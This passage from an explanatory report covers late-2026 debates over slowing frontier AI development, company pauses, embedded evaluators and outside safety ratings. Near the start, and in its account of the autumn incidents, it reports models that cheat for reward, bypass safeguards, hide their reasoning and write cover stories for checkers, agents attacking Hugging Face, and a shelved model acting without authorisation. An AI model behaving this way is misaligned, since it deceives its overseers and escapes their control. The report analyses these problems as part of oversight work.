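By November some employees' concerns went beyond speed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026) that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely.

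The sources gave her two technical reasons. First, as models become more capable, they also get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and they may bypass a safeguard if that raises the score. Second, models are becoming harder to monitor. The most advanced internal models reportedly show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is checking. Each problem makes the other worse, because a model that cheats more and explains itself less is harder to correct.

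Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third idea was to keep the best models internal and sell only some of their output.

Several employees at frontier companies also told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

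OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

Anthropic was right about internal models, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. Keeping a model in-house stops criminals from using it, but it also means fewer outsiders can find its flaws. The delayed model is also a relevant example, although the company gave no details that would let outsiders judge how long the delay was or what it cost.

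Neither company answered the charge about its executives in the replies Mills quotes. The charge is hard to assess because it seems to contradict Marks, who had said two months earlier that senior people were the most concerned. Amodei had signed the July letter, and he and Altman had both publicly called for a slower pace by then. Since they talk about the danger so often, they are almost certainly aware of it.

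Both accounts could be accurate. Marks may have had senior researchers in mind, while Mills's sources were talking about the people who run the business. Or executives may worry a great deal about superintelligence in general but know little about how the latest model behaved in testing. NASA's most senior officials were in a similar position before the Challenger launch. Reporting bad test results to executives quickly and without softening them would address that problem, but it won't help if executives have seen the results and want to go ahead anyway.

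The employees may also have complained because they lost an argument. People who do often say that the boss doesn't understand, but an executive who has also seen the company's bills and its rivals' plans may understand the risk and weigh it differently. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which decisions the sources had in mind.

The sources are a small share of the two companies' employees. The companies had about 16,000 employees between them on Trask's figures, so 25 people would be about one in 640, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. That is enough people to establish that a serious debate is taking place, but not that "many" employees hold a view, unless the sources are in a position to know what their colleagues think.

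### Who speaks, and what the shares do to them

News reports are a poor guide to how common an opinion is among staff. Employees who talk to reporters have usually decided that something is wrong, and reporters look for them because warnings are newsworthy. Engineers who are fairly relaxed about AI and plan to stay rarely get coverage, so the workforce seems more frightened than it is.

When worried employees resign, the remaining staff are less worried on average, so the company may look more united. Not all of those who leave do so over extinction risk. In one week of February 2026, an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

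AI companies pay researchers largely in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. An employee halfway through a four-year grant now worth $4 million would lose $2 million by resigning, and more if the share price was still rising. Many people in this position will stay and keep their doubts to themselves, especially just before the company goes public. Some will also find it easier to believe that the work is safe, because deciding otherwise could cost them so much money.

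Some worried researchers may stay because they sincerely believe that a careful person does more good inside the company than outside it, as Mishkin's coalition and Anthropic's founders both argue. But they also have a financial reason to stay, so an outsider can't tell whether the money or the argument persuaded a given person, and the person may not know either. Coxon's two months therefore matter much more than his 115 million views.

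In October, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If they are right, later silence from OpenAI's staff is even weaker evidence of contentment than before.

Surveying people who did not volunteer avoids these problems. AI Impacts, a research group, did this with machine learning researchers in 2022. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The second figure is close to Hubinger's, so his estimate is not unusual. But the survey is four years old, predates ChatGPT's effect on the field, and did not specifically poll the people who now build frontier models.

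A proper survey of a company's staff would not need to be large. If someone had picked 394 OpenAI employees at random and all had answered honestly, the result would probably have been within about five percentage points of the truth for the whole company. The 394 who signed the July letter chose to sign it, so they can't provide such an estimate. A useful survey would ask how likely employees think a catastrophe is, whether they have ever held back a concern, and whether they believe a delay for safety would hurt their careers. An outside pollster would have to run it anonymously, and the company would have to publish the results along with the number of people who refused to answer.

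## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026 and what companies then did

By September 2026, some chief executives were publicly voicing concerns that some of their employees had already raised. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay telling the industry, including his own company, to slow down. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, let in outside evaluators and proposed limits on AI, but kept building more capable models.

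### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI models had begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

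Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning is coherent, although waiting until 2026 to call for a slower pace also gave Anthropic three years to catch up with OpenAI.

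He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would embed outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast but can't slow it down.

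Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Two days later he added that "we do not mean 'stopping'", and that companies should strengthen their safeguards without waiting for legislation or regulatory exemptions, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

Elon Musk first replied, "Dario is right." He then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, that companies would use their models internally to build better ones.

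Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but Hassabis had given up running Google DeepMind five weeks earlier. The exception was Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued in August that slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

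### What followed, by date

The table marks an act as "costly" if a company that didn't believe in the danger would probably have avoided it, and as "cheap" if such a company would have done it anyway. Some acts are not yet testable because their value depends on what the company does next.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Google, xAI | Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's call | Cheap |
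| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Costly, but after an incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly |
| 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Signed the White House accord | Cheap |
| 8 October | Meta | Reported that it had delayed Muse | Not yet testable |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Gave METR access close to an employee's | Costly |
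| 16 November | OpenAI | Began a narrower evaluator pilot | Not yet testable |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Proposed common limits | Not yet testable |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed its next model to January | Costly |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research | Cheap |

OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, but stopping work on its best models while rivals continue plainly puts a company at a disadvantage. However, the pause followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training got access to a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company that cared only about lawsuits might also have paused for eleven days to find out what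 had gone wrong.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced safety concerns about the model, and that the company halted the rollout to balance its capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Unlike Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger disaster, the researchers who objected to a launch got their way. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, because few businesses want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

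Google and Meta kept announcing new models that autumn. Google had never said it would slow down, so it broke no promise, but Hassabis's support for the calls to slow down seems to have changed little there. Meta's delay of Muse can't be judged without the test results behind it.

The companies gave up very little by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories, which included the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to oversight that relies mainly on industry self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

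### Anthropic speeds up, then delays a model

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that on well-specified tasks the company was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they studied internal data from mid-August to late October, the period in which Amodei called for a slowdown.

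The contrast is embarrassing, but most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's essay. Anthropic had also invited METR in, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

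On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

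Unlike OpenAI's September pause, this delay did not follow an accident, so it is stronger evidence of caution. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would have used up about half of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

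Some of that work would have been worth doing anyway. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which any company with valuable secrets would want to do. Better security protects a company's lead as well as the public, who could be harmed if thieves misused a stolen model.

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Each founder holds at least 241 million shares, so each stake gained at least $3.5 billion. Other news may have moved the price, and Amodei could not have known how the market would react. But if investors reward delays, later delays will be weaker evidence that a company is willing to make a sacrifice.

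The 14-day waiting period is weaker. Amodei wants a law that would stop a company from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. He said that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that the company may lengthen it. But if a company released a new model every four months (a hypothetical interval) and couldn't do other useful work while it waited, a 14-day pause would slow each cycle by about 12%, whereas METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

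### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Embedded evaluators seemed to be a good example, since Altman promised them soon after Amodei did.

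Reuters reported in October that during negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic then became more open.

Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators work under stricter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval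 to publish.

OpenAI's pilot falls further short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by MPR News that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

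An assessor with tools and access to a model's training data can test the model for faults, such as deceiving people. Finding faults in the company, such as a team skipping a check because it was running late, usually requires reading what people wrote at the time or asking them in private.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developers' wishes, whether the model has tried to do so, and whether anyone would notice. thezvi describes the rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

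Those are fairly good terms for an outside assessor, and no law required OpenAI to offer them. But OpenAI described the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Apollo's two reports will provide more evidence, especially if they contain something OpenAI would rather not have published. At both companies, the evaluators also have their role because the company they are judging gave it to them.

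### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until researchers could monitor and understand models better. One possible milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions. He warned that AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring was unlikely to improve as quickly.

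Pachocki proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and average these values over a long text, so a lower score means better prediction.

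According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. A score of 0.7 would mean a probability of about 50%.

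These small differences matter. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a strong reason to stop before that range until monitoring improves.

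He did not name the first limit or give a date for it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. It was also unclear how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without these details, even a willing rival could not accept the offer.

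Perplexity also has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki listed. Developers test their models on different text, so their scores are not comparable. A model that reasons at length can do more without scoring any better, so a company could keep to the limit and still build something much more dangerous. OpenAI took its figures from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's published figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A common limit would make the leading company wait while its rivals caught up, so whether it would hurt or help OpenAI depends on whether OpenAI is ahead. Nobody can tell whether it is until its rivals publish comparable figures.

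Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They wrote that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond our understanding might also be beyond our control. They also wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had asked for something close to this. But Altman and Brockman proposed it as a shared standard, and did not say that OpenAI would stop at the threshold if the others refused.

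### What the companies asked governments for

Lobbying is a useful check on what leaders say, because a company that fears a race should want rules that bind it and its competitors. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for the US government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei proposed extending that power to training and internal use. He also called for compulsory testing and a legal limit on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

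The main dispute over state AI bills is about whether a federal law should stop states from making their own rules, which is called pre-emption. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei opposing broad pre-emption and saying that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Both positions expose Anthropic to more legal risk, so they support the claim that it wants real constraints.

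Anthropic's record on state bills is more mixed. Amodei wrote in a post copied in The Code that the company supported SB 53, which became California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but was "ambivalent" about SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A company can also comply with a law without changing much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

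In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor asking the state to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already agreed to work with the federal agency and signed the European code, so it might have satisfied California by doing nothing new. It had a fair point that fifty sets of state rules could cost a lot without making anyone safer. But the federal agreements were voluntary, and a company can usually leave a voluntary agreement more easily than it can avoid a legal requirement.

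By September 2026 Altman was calling for consistent federal safety requirements. That is compatible with the 2025 letter, since OpenAI had always preferred national rules. Accepting federal requirements that states could add to, as Amodei does, would be a real change for OpenAI.

Meta paid for political committees known as super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In October 2025 Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that these and another industry committee, Leading the Future, were expected to push for AI rules that suited the companies. He doubted that such spending decides elections. Meta's spending was at least consistent with Zuckerberg's stated belief that slowing down is dangerous. Such spending would be harder to defend at a company whose leader was calling for a slower pace.

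When Amodei published his September essay, the kind of law he wanted seemed unlikely because Trump opposed one, so asking for it risked little. After the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterms, Congress might consider his five principles. Whether Anthropic still supports them once lawmakers specify penalties and waiting periods will be a much better test of its commitment than either essay.

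### The case that alarm is good for business

Sceptics say that AI companies profit from frightening people, because a product that could take over the internet sounds worth buying and investors may pay more for a company that claims to be close to superintelligence. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) points out that the autumn's warnings came shortly before important elections and while Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking money ahead of expected stock market listings.

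Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. This could be true even if every executive is sincere. But the autumn debate was also about that summer's break-ins, so it did not entirely neglect present harms.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit its leading firms. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs tests so costly that no generic medicines reach the market. If the government could block any model that failed its tests, open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's paid models, might suffer most because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

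According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Both California bills exempted smaller companies. This answers the charge as it applies to start-ups, but not as it applies to large developers of open models, such as Meta or Alibaba. A rule that benefits Anthropic can also be good for safety, so the benefit to the company doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

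A better reply to the marketing charge is that the companies gave up sales. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" sacrificed revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, agrees that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, which is hard to reconcile with a sales campaign.

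Evidence from staff, such as Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' private messages, also counts against the marketing theory. Marketing may well explain the timing and tone of some executives' statements, but it is a poor explanation for their employees' fear.

### Why a company that believes in the danger may still race

The usual explanation for why companies build technology they fear is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if two companies both race and 10% if both slow down. If only one slows down, the other takes its customers and keeps racing, and the chance is still 19%. Both companies would prefer to slow down together, but each gains little by doing it alone.

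The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully excuse a company that thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction. Reducing that risk from 20% to 19% would save about 80 million lives on average, which is worth far more than any company's market share. A company that sincerely believes this can therefore justify racing only by claiming that slowing down alone would not reduce the risk, or would increase it by letting a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic claims this. It may be right, but that depends on how careless its rivals are and how far behind they are.

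The most common argument that restraint would backfire is competition from China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to combine a slower pace with tighter limits on chip exports and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He estimates that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so competition from China is a reason to limit the length of a pause but not to refuse a short one.

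Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a joint slowdown. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A promise by the largest AI companies to withhold products could look like the first kind. A Lawfare article proposes legal protection for responsible coordination and official guidance that would put good-faith safety research under the more lenient rule of reason. Another Lawfare article quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, and warns that antitrust law may discourage this.

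But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, or from supporting a law that would make every company slow down. Nor does it stop OpenAI from letting assessors read its Slack messages. The racing argument becomes an excuse when a company uses it to avoid precautions that would hardly affect its position, or when it says it would stop if others did but never names terms the others could accept.

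By that standard, Anthropic had the better case in late 2026, because it delayed a model without waiting for anyone else and gave METR real access. Its 14-day wait was much less impressive, since the company had itself decided that 60 to 90 days was right. OpenAI's request for common limits will look more serious if it proposes a number, a milestone and someone to check them. xAI had offered little beyond Musk's agreement. Meta can't use this argument, because Zuckerberg doesn't accept that slowing down together would help.

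Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, a question the writer Scott Alexander has raised. Someone who races only because others do should be able to say yes. But Amodei also rejects a pause because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and believes it can be safe, and those reasons would apply even if China and every rival agreed to stop. If they are decisive for him, competition explains only how fast Anthropic builds AI, and he would want to build it even without rivals.

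## How outside assessors score the companies

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delayed model are good evidence about single decisions, but comparing companies from such episodes is hard. Two groups have tried to make comparison easier by scoring the companies. The Future of Life Institute grades them on almost everything outsiders can find out about their safety work. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scores only the text of the companies' safety frameworks. Neither group has studied the companies from the inside, and they sometimes rank the same two companies in opposite order.

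### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing and lobbying. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence in the areas they knew best and gave each company a letter grade in each of those areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

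| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
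| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI's fell by only 0.03, although its grade appears to have dropped, and the text of the July edition still lists it as a C+ in one place. The scores are averages of a few people's judgments, so a difference that small isn't meaningful.

The falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss, though part of the change may come from the method. Two of the eight experts on the Future of Life Institute's December panel had left by July, and one new member had joined. The institute had also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use. xAI did not answer the July survey, although it had answered in December. Answering is one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for that and also gives the panel less evidence on the others. The reviewers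 had more serious complaints about xAI, however: they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. The grades therefore leave out the year's worst failures and the pauses that followed.

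Only one of the 37 indicators deals directly with safety culture. It assesses whether employees feel able to report a concern, based on leaders' behavior, third-party findings and past cases. It is one of four indicators in the governance and accountability area, so it would count for about 4% of a company's overall score if the experts weighted all areas equally and all indicators equally within each area. The institute admits that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

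The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated people who spoke up in ways that did not match their policies. They thought the mismatch was worst at Meta, which has a reasonable written policy but has enforced an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. No one had reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers noted this in the companies' favour, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

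### What the existential-safety marks measure

The index gives a separate mark for existential safety, based on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, how it monitors its models internally, and how much safety research it does or supports. No company scored above D in December. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI reached D+.

The panel grades against an absolute standard, and it gave Anthropic a D+ even though the founders started the company because of this danger. Reviewers said that even the three strongest companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Those three scored above the rest because of their research and their help for outside researchers. The grade also fits what Anthropic's own head of alignment science said in September, that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A low mark is not evidence of indifference,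 because a company can take the danger very seriously and still lack a plan when nobody has found one.

The scale is also too coarse to show differences among the lowest-scoring companies. Meta and Mistral both received an F. Meta has added loss of control to its framework, and the reviewers gave it some credit for starting to engage with the subject, while Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the danger.

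Some of the marks depend on disputed science. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A researcher who thinks overseers must be able to detect deception before they can prevent it would probably have given Anthropic and Google DeepMind higher marks.

### Scoring the words of a safety framework

SaferAI's researchers published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passages from all twelve would have scored 54%.

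Three of the criteria concern culture:

- For "tone from the top", the framework has to contain language that makes clear the company's strong commitment to managing the risks of its models.
- For "risk culture", it has to promise to build such a culture, or include parts of one, such as risk training, safety drills or continuous updates to the framework.
- For "speak-up culture", it has to set out clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report breaches.

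The table gives the scores of the five companies in the study that other sections of this reference cover in detail.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The highest score, 75%, went to the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training in information security. xAI also scored 50%, partly for saying it might survey employees about how they expect AI to develop.

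### Why xAI beats Google DeepMind on tone

xAI and Anthropic each scored 50% on tone from the top, while Google DeepMind scored 10%. In the index published the same month, DeepMind was almost a full grade ahead of xAI, and by July its lead had grown to 1.36 points, more than a full grade.

The two results are compatible because the assessors looked at different things. SaferAI's researchers gave xAI credit for saying in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models" and for calling loss of control one of the most salient risks in the public's mind. They found no substantial commitment from DeepMind's leaders in its framework, which says only that it is meant to complement Google's existing safety practices. DeepMind got no credit for Shane Legg's long record of warning about extinction because that record isn't in the framework. xAI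 lost no marks on tone for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, although the researchers mention the release elsewhere as a broken promise.

The tone score therefore measures whether a company has put a commitment in writing. A written commitment has some value because employees can quote it to their managers, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But a document can't show how much staff see their leaders prioritize safety. Former xAI employees, speaking anonymously, described safety at the company as a "dead org". If they were right, the tone of xAI's framework had little effect on its staff.

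SaferAI's researchers based Anthropic's 50% score on the May 2025 version of its policy. They supported the score partly by quoting a passage that describes the policy as a first-of-its-kind public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, so the score reflects only what it was willing to promise in 2025.

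The index draws on more evidence, including research, test results, lawsuits and press reports, so it comes closer to measuring conduct. But it also measures much besides safety culture. DeepMind scores higher than xAI partly because of its watermarks, benchmark scores and published research, none of which shows whether a worried engineer at Google can delay a launch.

The culture criteria hardly affect SaferAI's overall ranking. Together they are a tenth of one of the four equally weighted areas, or 2.5% of the total. If Google DeepMind copied enough of Anthropic's wording to match its culture scores, DeepMind's overall score would rise by just over one percentage point.

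### How nuclear assessors study culture

Nuclear operators and regulators look beyond a plant's policies to judge its safety culture. The IAEA's recommended methods include anonymous questionnaires, confidential interviews, group discussions, document reviews, and observation of people at work. Assessors might sit in on planning meetings and shift handovers to see what happens when someone raises a problem that would delay a repair.

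Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. A questionnaire can reach everybody and shows how common an opinion is, but not why people hold it. Interviews can explain the answers, although people may be guarded with a stranger. Observation shows what people do, but they may behave better while someone is watching. If staff say in the questionnaire that they can stop a job, but the assessors then watch a supervisor dismiss an objection, the assessors have found something no published policy would have revealed.

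In the United States, plant operators carry out most of these assessments themselves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets more involved when a plant performs badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's owner investigated and put much of the blame on managers who had focused on production. In 2006, the Commission gave safety culture more weight in its oversight. It now expects an independent assessment of safety culture at plants with the most serious problems, and its own specialists examine the culture too.

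No frontier developer appears to have published an assessment like this. The institute's survey went to companies, so its answers are official. xAI's possible survey covers employees' forecasts, not whether they dare to object. METR's staff at Anthropic are probably best placed to do something similar because their access is close to an employee's, but their job is to assess the risks of the company's AI systems.

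An AI company that ran such a survey would have to look at the results team by team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a company's 5,000 employees feel comfortable raising a concern, but only 16 of the 40 people who test models before release do. The company-wide figure would hide the problem in the team where silence is most dangerous. Publishing results for such a small team could reveal how individuals answered, so an outside assessor would need to see the details and report on them in general terms.

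### The European code on risk culture

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes close to asking for this kind of evidence. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to "promoting a healthy risk culture". They must take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The code gives seven examples of what would indicate a healthy culture:

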